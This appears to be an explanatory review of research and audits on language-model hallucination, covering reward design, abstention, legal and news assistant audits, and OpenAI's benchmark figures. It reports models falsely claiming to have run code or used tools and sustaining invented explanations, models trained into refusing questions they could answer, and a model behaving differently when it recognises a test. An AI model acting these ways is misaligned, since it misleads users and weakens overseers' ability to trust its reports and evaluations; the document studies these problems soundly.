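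The math experiment and comparisons of models that can either reason or answer directly both suggest that tool practice isn't the whole cause. Turning reasoning on in Qwen3 8B raised its hallucination rate from 4.1% to 5.4% with no tool and from 36.2% to 56.8% with an unrelated one. A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the rise in hallucination, because the model trained to reason with tools lost less than three points on two tests of that ability.

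Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model. After the math training, the model's internal activity had changed more on requests for tools than on math problems. They suggest this could disrupt how it handles tools. But when they trained a model on tools, its activity changed about equally on both. These changes accompany tool hallucination but don't show what causes it.

### What this means for giving models tools

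Every request in the test was impossible, so these results don't show that giving a model search makes it less accurate. The same training that raised tool hallucination also improved the model's use of working tools, from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate benchmark. The problem arises when a tool is missing, broken or unsuitable. A user who then asks a chatbot to check today's exchange rate may receive an invented rate and a claim that the model looked it up, which is more misleading than an ordinary guess.

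Software outside the model can easily prevent some of this. It can return an error when the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, and it can show users which searches ran. It is harder to catch a model that writes that it has used a tool when it hasn't, as in the restaurant example.

In this experiment, telling the model not to use tools that weren't provided lowered its hallucination rate when no tool was available only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and dishonest replies lowered the rate to 55.8%, but the model's score on the original tool task fell from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that reducing tool hallucination unavoidably makes a model less useful.

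In the earlier experiment by Ross and colleagues, similar training nearly stopped an Nvidia model from making up tools without reducing its ability to call the right one, so "unavoidably" is too strong. OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on tasks with broken tools, and GPT-5 gave far fewer deceptive replies about a failed browser than o3 did. Whether there is a trade-off may depend on the training examples and how badly the model behaves before training.

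### False facts on the way to a right answer

When training rewards a model for a correct final answer, it makes all the text that led to that answer more likely. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes that Mount Everest is in Arizona, corrects itself, and then correctly answers "Mount Everest". The reward makes the false claim about Arizona more likely too.

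To test whether models learn false claims from reasoning that ends in a right answer, the researchers trained six open models on two sets of factual questions and collected such claims. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and checked how often the model chose the false claim before and after the training step that rewarded it. The rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, but by only 0.17 points for false claims about questions outside the training set, so the increase wasn't just a general change in the models' confidence.

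The models learned retracted claims about as strongly as the others, to within 0.2 points. Rewarding false claims had the strongest effect on the hardest questions, as expected from the GRPO formula, which gives a right answer the largest advantage when it is the only one in its group. After a false claim had been rewarded, the models chose "none of the above" 7.23 points less often when it was an option. A second pass through the training data didn't erase the claims, and a penalty for drifting from the original model reduced the effect only slightly.

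This is good evidence that rewards can teach models falsehoods, but it doesn't show that their final answers became less accurate. Choosing a false claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. In a separate check, the models also became more likely to generate the false claims when asked the original questions. But two passes of the same training improved accuracy on new questions by about 3% on one dataset and 9% on the other, so the training may add some false beliefs while improving recall overall.

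*The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025), later published as *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More*, had already proposed checking the reasoning itself. Its method splits the reasoning into sentences and compares each with Wikipedia passages about the question. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. If an otherwise successful answer contains a false sentence, the method reverses that sentence's advantage, so training makes the sentence less likely.

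They trained Qwen 2.5 7B this way on 8,000 math problems and 2,000 factual questions. Its score for truthful answers on TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Its accuracy on a set of harder math problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%, so the factual checks didn't prevent it from learning to reason. It also did better on math and factual tests than a version trained on the same questions but rewarded only for final answers.

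The method needs a reliable source for every factual question, which is hard to provide for all the subjects people ask about. Atmakuru and Goyal also point out that reasoning often involves trying an idea and rejecting it, so penalizing every false sentence could discourage a model from exploring. Li and Ng's math results are encouraging on this point, but they used the Wikipedia checks only on the factual questions.

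### Sparse rewards

Li and Ng also offer a mathematical explanation for why rewarding final answers leads to hallucination. If a model has probability p of answering correctly, only a fraction p of its attempts produces any learning signal. The signal's standard deviation is √((1 − p)/p) times its average. At p = 0.5 the two are equal, but at p = 0.01 the standard deviation is about ten times the average, which makes training erratic.

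To find the rare right answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, and most of those are false. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so it gets no signal to change.

This account explains why training may fail to correct an error, but it explains less well why errors would increase, because a model stuck on a wrong answer was already wrong. It also doesn't cover declining to answer, because it divides answers only into right and wrong. Wei and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence about why wrong answers rise, since changing the reward for declining removed most of them.

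### The same models with opposite results

Li and Ng base their broader claim, that reasoning training greatly increases hallucination, on a comparison of released models. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about models trained with both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on examples of reasoning. All four such models answered more factual questions correctly than their ordinary counterparts. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the disagreement as unresolved.

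Both groups tested DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and so did Yin and colleagues.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, right answers | 23.8% | 28.5% | R1 |
| TriviaQA, right answers | 76.8% | 79.0% | R1 |
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 53.0% | 45.2% | V3 |
| HalluQA, truthful answers in Chinese | 59.1% | 51.1% | V3 |
| HaluEval, choosing the true answer of two | 70.6% | 51.8% | V3 |
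| Inventing or misusing a tool when none is available | 10.8% | 17.6% | V3 |

R1 recalled more facts but did worse at avoiding misconceptions, judging suggested answers and reporting that a tool was missing. Whether the reasoning model in this pair hallucinates more or less therefore depends on the test.

Yao and colleagues also measured only accuracy, which can rise along with the share of wrong answers if a model declines less often, as happened with Llama under the two-way reward in *TruthRL*. Their evidence on calibration is more relevant. They repeatedly asked one model with the combined training the same questions and measured the gap between how consistent its answers were and how often they were right. The average gap was 0.120, compared with 0.146 for the model it started from. The gap grew in models with only one of the two kinds of training.

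Those models were also less accurate. One trained by reinforcement learning alone fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA, and a small Llama model trained only to imitate R1 fell from 63.2% to 47.2%. But some of these failures weren't hallucinations, because Yao and colleagues counted a response as wrong if the model repeated itself until it ran out of space without giving an answer.

The paper also reports a test of whether the models' internal activity still indicated which answers would be right. Nine of the ten accuracy figures for this test are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so a reporting error seems likely and the result is weak evidence.

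Li and Ng's figures need similar caution. The steepest declines were in models trained to imitate R1, not in models that were themselves trained with reinforcement learning. One of the models trained to imitate R1 picked the true answer from two options only 11.6% of the time, far below the 50% expected from guessing, probably partly because some of its replies never chose an option. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was an exception, doing better than GPT-4o on all three hallucination tests, by 3 to 8 points.

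Some models also decline to answer more often when they reason, as GPT-5.2 did on HalluHard's short questions about obscure subjects, so reasoning doesn't have a consistent effect on abstention.

### When a model learns to refuse everything

Rewarding abstention can make a model abstain too often. *TIAR (2026)* points out that the three-way reward in *TruthRL* makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above one half. A larger penalty for errors raises that threshold, but it can also stop a model from answering at all.

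Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how training can make a model answer too rarely. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it is at least 82% likely to be right. If its answers lose points on average, training lowers its tendency to answer, even on questions it would get right, because it uses much of the same internal machinery to decide whether to answer any question. As it answers less, it has fewer chances to earn a reward that would reverse the trend. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model weakens at the same rate, so it doesn't restore the model's tendency to answer.

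The average score meanwhile rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress. Within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. A single run with a larger model eventually recovered.

GRPO can also cancel out the size of the penalty for wrong answers, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. If only one of eight attempts gives an answer and the rest decline, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong. The model then learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right, although the developer intended a threshold of 82%.

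Che and colleagues propose separating the answer from the decision to show it. During training, the model always answers and also reports its confidence c, from 0 to 1. The confidence report earns 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a right answer earns an additional reward. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, reporting 30% earns 0.79 on average and reporting 90% earns only 0.43, so the model earns the most by reporting its actual chance of being right. After training, software can withhold answers below a confidence threshold chosen for the situation. In their experiments, this method simultaneously improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

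Other researchers keep abstention as a choice during training but adjust its reward. *KARL (2026)* reports that fixed three-way rewards can make a model decline so often early in training that its attempts are all alike and it stops learning. *To Answer or to Abstain (2026)*, which trains models that search, gives a smaller reward for declining a question the model can probably answer and reduces that reward further when the model declines too often.

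A fixed reward doesn't always cause collapse. The models in *TruthRL* started with accuracy well below 50%, so answering everything would have lost them points, but Llama still answered about half the questions without retrieval. Qwen's 91% refusal rate on the hardest set looks more like the problem that Che and colleagues describe.

### From small open models to the leading ones

Researchers use small open models because they can retrain them cheaply and change one thing at a time. The basic incentive doesn't depend on size. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer earn the same reward, a large model has no more reason to decline than a small one. How strongly a model responds does seem to vary, as further comparisons by Yin and colleagues show:

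| Model | No tool, ordinary version | No tool, reasoning version | Unrelated tool, ordinary version | Unrelated tool, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 3.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.7% | 6.1% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2, 1 trillion parameters | 1.0% | 4.4% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

The reasoning version did worse in every case, but with no tool the increase was much smaller in the large models than in the smallest. With 296 requests per test, the difference for Qwen3 235B with no tool is only about seven replies and could be chance. None of the models came near the 90% rate of the specially trained 7B model, so that figure is a poor guide to what a leading model would do.

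The effect of a penalty also depends on how much the model knows. At a penalty of 1, a model loses points by answering everything only if it is right less than half the time. On hard factual questions, most small models are below that level, while the best models in late 2026 are well above it. The best models should therefore be less prone to collapse and lose fewer right answers when they learn to abstain. Consistent with this, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models (2026)* reports that moderate rewards for abstention reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models. But at a penalty of 4.5, even a model that is right 79% of the time would lose points by answering everything.

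Developers of leading models can also combine many kinds of training, including practice with missing information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that Llama models with 405 billion parameters were barely better at abstaining than those with 8 billion, so size alone probably won't solve the problem. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained to admit when it couldn't do a task, did somewhat better than o3 on the same benchmark.

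The experiments make it plausible that rewards for final answers contributed to o3's errors about people. Confirming this would require versions of o3 from before and after each stage of training, like the versions of Tülu that its developers released.

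## Audits and records of AI products in use

Audits of AI products have found many wrong or badly sourced answers, even from tools that look up documents before answering. In the best-known audit of legal research tools, they hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. In a 2025 study of news assistants, journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers. These studies tested products that people used, but they can't show how many errors the lookups prevented or caused.

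### What audits and incident records can show

A benchmark usually tests a model with settings that the tester chooses, while an audit tests a finished product, which combines a model with a search tool, a document collection and instructions hidden from the customer. The product's model may also differ from the one in published benchmarks. OpenAI says in its GPT-6 Astra announcement that ordinary ChatGPT conversations use a slightly different version of GPT-5.6 Sol from the one it offers to developers.

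An incident record, such as a list of court cases involving invented citations, collects errors after they have caused trouble. It can show that a user missed a mistake and what happened as a result, which benchmarks don't test.

Auditors usually can't turn off a commercial product's search, so they can't compare its answers to the same questions with and without search. People who compile incident records know how many failures they have found, but not how often people used the product without any, so they can't calculate a failure rate. Companies also keep changing their products, so by the time an audit is published, it may describe a version that customers can no longer buy.

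### Legal research tools built on retrieval

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, they introduced chatbots that retrieve legal documents and use them to answer questions. A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero", and LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested those claims in *Hallucination-Free?*, an audit led from Stanford University.

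The researchers wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they couldn't later pick only the ones the products got wrong. Of these, 80 were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice, and 70 depended on a particular place or time, such as a question about an overturned case. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption. One of these asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

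The researchers pasted each question into the products by hand and reviewed the replies themselves. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals, irrelevant answers and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete.

The table combines their results with the rates for individual products in LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an article in an online journal about legal research. Some figures are 100% minus the others.

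| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | under 23% | over 60% | about 17% | over 42% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had nearly the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of practical guides, gave an incomplete reply to most questions. When it gave a full answer with citations, that answer was about twice as likely to be a hallucination as a full answer from Lexis+ AI.

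GPT-4, answering without retrieval, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the products differed from GPT-4 in other ways too. Westlaw's product is the closest match because it appears to use GPT-4, but its maker also added instructions and other processing. GPT-4's rate also varied with the questions. In an earlier Stanford study of legal questions, it was 58%, compared with 69% for GPT-3.5 and 88% for Llama 2.

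Checking that the cited case exists would miss many of the errors. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it described a real case from Virginia in which another judge wrote the opinion. In another reply, Lexis+ AI applied a test for abortion laws from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The reply linked to a case that no court had overturned but that had relied on *Casey*.

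The *Casey* error also shows why retrieval is especially hard in law. Two passages can have almost the same wording while only one applies, because the other comes from a different state or an earlier year.

Whether LexisNexis' advertising was false depends on how "hallucination" is defined. Its citations linked to real documents, so they had no reference failures. Magesh and colleagues object that by this standard, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also be "hallucination-free". Thomson Reuters executives used "hallucination" in two ways, once apparently only for invented cases and laws, and once for any plausible but completely false response.

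The products in this audit are now old. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a 2024 summary of the paper's first version, put Westlaw's hallucination rate at over 34%. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it seems to describe earlier versions of the products. That caution is reasonable for the percentages, but the distinction between a real citation and one that supports the claim is still useful, because Fan and colleagues found that much newer models with web search also give real citations that don't support their claims.

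### A later test that included lawyers

The evaluation company Vals AI found much better results in a newer test, *VLAIR*, though it included none of the products in the Stanford audit. The test compared three specialized legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT, which could search the web, and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms contributed 200 questions with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians then scored the replies from July 2025 without knowing who or what had written them.

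On questions they could answer, the legal tools averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. The overall scores, which also covered the quality of sources and presentation, were 74% to 78% for the AI products and 69% for the lawyers. Most benchmarks don't include human scores, which makes it hard to judge whether an error rate is unusually high for the work.

The graders gave partial credit, and an answer could lose points by being incomplete, so an accuracy score of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of the answers were hallucinations. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for missing details. They also received fewer zeros than the AI products.

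The specialized tools' advantage over ChatGPT was in their sources, which scored six points higher on average. ChatGPT did better only on questions that needed the latest information, probably because it could search the open web while the legal tools often searched only their own databases. When ChatGPT couldn't find a particular judgment or law, it sometimes reported this and then answered from memory. These answers received partial points, and readers at least knew that they had no source.

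Results were more mixed when a question didn't make clear which sources to consult. Vals AI suggests that lawyers could supply this context, but the products couldn't ask for it in the test because the testers answered no follow-up questions. The testers also told the products which jurisdictions to search, a detail that real users might leave out. On the 14 questions involving more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average, although ChatGPT's didn't fall.

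Vendors chose whether to take part and could withdraw before publication, so the results may favor products whose makers expected to do well. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders were absent. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is its customer. The Stanford researchers didn't need the companies' permission to publish, which is a major strength of their older study. Because the products, questions and scoring differ, the two tests can't show how much legal tools improved between them.

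### Invented citations in court filings

Vals AI's report cites more than 370 cases worldwide in which people used AI to prepare court submissions that contained invented citations or incorrect legal analysis. These cases are good evidence that hallucinations get past professionals who have a duty to check their work, but they are little help in judging whether models are getting better or worse.

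The count depends on how many people use AI for legal writing, how often the AI makes mistakes, and how often users miss them. Suppose lawyers use AI for 10,000 filings in one year and 1% contain an invented citation, which makes 100 faulty filings. If they use it for 100,000 filings the next year and the rate falls to 0.25%, there will be 250 faulty filings, even though each filing is only a quarter as likely to contain an invented citation.

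Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for invented cases, so they probably find a larger share of them than they did in 2023. The count is a running total, so it can't fall. It could therefore keep rising even though Queen and Zou found that many recent models rarely invent references.

The count also misses errors. A judge can quickly find that a case doesn't exist, but it takes much longer to find that a real case doesn't support the argument. If search replaces invented cases with misused real ones, as it partly did for GPT-5.2-thinking on HalluHard, the count may fall more than the actual number of errors does.

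### Assistants answering questions about the news

News is a hard test for search because the correct answer can change overnight. In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published a study covering 22 media organizations in 18 countries. Journalists assessed about 3,000 answers in 14 languages from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

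They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as missing or misleading attribution, which affected 31%. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 20% is closer to a hallucination rate than the 45%, which also includes answers that lacked context or presented opinion as fact.

Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, so the average is a poor guide to any one assistant. The assistants rarely refused to answer. Some still named Francis as the current pope in late May or June 2025, weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. They could have looked this up, so access to current information didn't prevent the error.

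The journalists asked the assistants to use reporting from the journalists' own organizations where possible. This made it easier to check how the assistants treated that reporting, but ordinary users seldom ask for a particular broadcaster, and the request may have changed which sources the assistants chose. The study also didn't test the assistants without search, so it can't show whether they would have made more errors from memory, though for recent events they almost certainly would have.

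NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly gives ten leading chatbots prompts based on false claims circulating online. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the chatbots stopped declining to answer, and the share of replies that repeated the false claim almost doubled. The last two rows of the table show NewsGuard's results on two of the usual error measures, counting a reply that corrects the claim as right.

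| Reply | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Selective risk | 26% | 35% |
| Guess rate | 37% | 100% |

Out of every 100 prompts, the chatbots attempted 31 more than a year earlier. They corrected 14 more false claims and repeated 17 more. Similarly, OpenAI's o3 attempted more questions than o1 did, and so gave more right answers and even more wrong ones.

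NewsGuard attributes the increase to web search. In 2024, many chatbots declined to discuss recent events because their training data were too old. Once they could search, they answered from the pages they found, some of which came from propaganda sites designed to look like local news. This explanation is plausible and fits the controlled experiments in which search made models less likely to decline. But the chatbots' underlying models and the false claims in the test had also changed. Separating these causes would require giving the same prompts to the same models with search switched off.

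Some of the repeated claims also weren't hallucinations in the usual sense. NewsGuard tests each claim with a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone who wants to spread it. A chatbot that writes a false article on request has done something harmful, but it hasn't necessarily misled the person who asked. The 35% is therefore not the chance that someone with an honest question about the news will get a false answer.

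*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a more recent audit by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, found fewer outright falsehoods. It is the first report from a benchmark the charity runs. Staff asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks, then assessed repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

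Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central false claim behind some of the more sensitive questions. But the chatbots repeatedly presented outdated figures or policies as current, and rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Citations were inconsistent, and one model failed to give a coherent answer.

The errors about different parts of the UK are an example of what can happen when a question is underspecified. A person who asks what help they can get may not mention where they live, because they don't know that the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

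Unlike most audits, Full Fact's repeated its questions daily, which can help distinguish a lasting gap in a chatbot's knowledge from an unlucky reply. A user who gets the right answer one day has no reason to suspect that the chatbot gave a wrong one the day before. The results don't provide a reliable error rate for British public affairs in general, because Full Fact asked only 22 questions and chose subjects where a wrong answer could affect people's rights.

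### Incomplete wording in real queries

Auditors write their own questions, which may be clearer than what people usually type. According to Sadi and colleagues, Watson and colleagues (2026) analyzed 369,837 real queries and found that hallucination was more common when a query was underspecified or had clauses nested deeply inside other clauses.

The sample is large enough that the link is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the missing details may not have caused the errors. Incomplete queries may differ from complete ones in other ways. For example, someone who knows little about a technical subject may leave out a detail because they don't know that it matters, and the subject may also be one that models often get wrong.

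Results from the experiment by Sadi and colleagues show how large this effect could be. Their models gave wrong answers to 57% of the specialist questions they attempted and 34% of the general ones. If three-quarters of the incomplete queries in a collection were about specialist subjects, but only a quarter of the complete ones were, models with those error rates would get about 52% of the incomplete queries wrong and 40% of the complete ones. This 12-point gap would appear even if the missing details had no effect on accuracy.

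By coincidence, that is almost the same as the 13-point increase that Sadi and colleagues measured in their experiment, whose paired questions rule out this explanation. Analysts of real queries can reduce the problem by comparing queries on similar subjects, but they can only adjust for differences they have measured.

Sadi and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2026), who estimated that a large share of benchmark questions are underspecified and found that rewriting them raised accuracy. This is closer to an experiment because the researchers changed the wording themselves, and it supports the idea that missing details cause errors. However, benchmark questions aren't a sample of what people ask. The experiments make a causal link likely, and the analysis of real queries suggests the pattern also occurs outside the laboratory. It is still unknown how many everyday hallucinations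 a clarifying question could prevent.

### Claims about actions that never happened

Models sometimes make false statements about their own actions. In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3. The model often claimed to have run code, although it had no tool for doing so in the test.

In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. The model gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have checked it with a program. When the user pointed out the error, the model blamed a copying mistake and still claimed to have used a program. In other conversations, it claimed to have done calculations on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

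A person who would check a guess may not check a number that a program has supposedly tested. Asking the model how it got the answer doesn't help if it invents the explanation too.

Transluce found that OpenAI's other reasoning models made similar claims, and did so more often than its ordinary GPT models. One possible cause is training that rewards only the final result, which would fit the later experiments on tool hallucination by Yin and colleagues. Transluce also suggested a cause specific to these products. OpenAI's software removed the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation after each reply, so when a user asked how it had reached an answer, the model had no record to consult and made up a plausible account instead of saying that it didn't know.

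The investigation can't show how often this happened in ordinary use, because Transluce looked for these claims deliberately, partly by having another model question o3 and press it for explanations. It also tested a pre-release version. The investigation did establish that a model could sustain a false account over several replies, which a benchmark of single questions and short answers wouldn't detect.

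OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using coding tasks that tend to provoke false reports about completed actions, checks or access to tools. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In another test, the model needed a search tool that wasn't available, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally adds to discourage such claims, so the rates in its products may be lower.

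### OpenAI's changing hallucination figure

When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a rate of 4.2% on an "internal hallucination benchmark", compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, a *Fortune* report, Forlini (2026) used archived copies of the announcement to show that these figures changed later that day. A copy from 5:20 p.m. listed 2% for Astra and 9.4% for Sol. By the following evening, OpenAI had restored the original figures.

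The temporary figures showed a larger relative improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 2.9 times GPT-6 Astra's in the original version and 4.7 times in the revised one. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the test run. The spokesperson said the company had made corrections so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform.

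That explanation is reasonable for small changes, and Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an outside evaluation specialist, also told Forlini that late revisions are common. But a variation of a few points matters a lot when the whole rate is 4.2%. Chen wants companies to report what changed in a test whenever they revise a score.

Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, made the more basic criticism that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and doesn't even include the number of test items. OpenAI's reply to Forlini addressed the changing numbers but not this criticism.

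The number of items determines how much of a difference could be due to chance. A measured rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points either way with 500 independent items, and about 0.6 points with 5,000. The difference between 4.2% and 12.2% would be convincing in either case. The change from 4.2% to 2% could be close to ordinary variation with 500 items, but with 5,000 it would need an explanation other than chance.

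OpenAI doesn't define what counted as a hallucination, either. It lists the result among its alignment tests. OpenAI also says elsewhere in the announcement that GPT-6 Astra is three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its capabilities, which matches the ratio of 4.2% to 12.2%. If the benchmark measures only what models claim about their own capabilities, the 4.2% isn't an estimate of how often GPT-6 Astra gets facts about the world wrong.

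The system card also reports a separate test of factual errors, using ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged as containing a mistake. OpenAI checks whether the new model's response contains any factual error and whether it repeats the one the user reported. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, especially at settings with very little reasoning. OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use because it selected conversations that tend to produce hallucinations.

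This selection can also exaggerate the difference between models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong, but mostly different ones. If testers then give both models the 100 questions that the old one got wrong, the old model may repeat 70 of its errors while the new one makes only 20, although the two are equally accurate overall. OpenAI took its conversations from users of "prior models", so the comparison may be unfair to GPT-5.6 Sol if many of the flagged errors came from that model or closely related ones.

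User reports also miss the errors that people don't notice, so an obviously wrong date is more likely to enter the test than a subtle misreading of a medical paper. Even so, these conversations contain the kinds of requests that people really make. OpenAI has continued to use the test, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), about the GPT-6.1 Terra model, has a section on it.

Developers' tests can also mislead if a model recognizes them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the two models' system card, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had similar results to the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment measures but showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that the similar scores may hide a decline. If a model is more careful to admit a failed search when it detects a test, the tests will understate how often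 it fails to do so in ordinary use, and only records from that use could reveal the difference.
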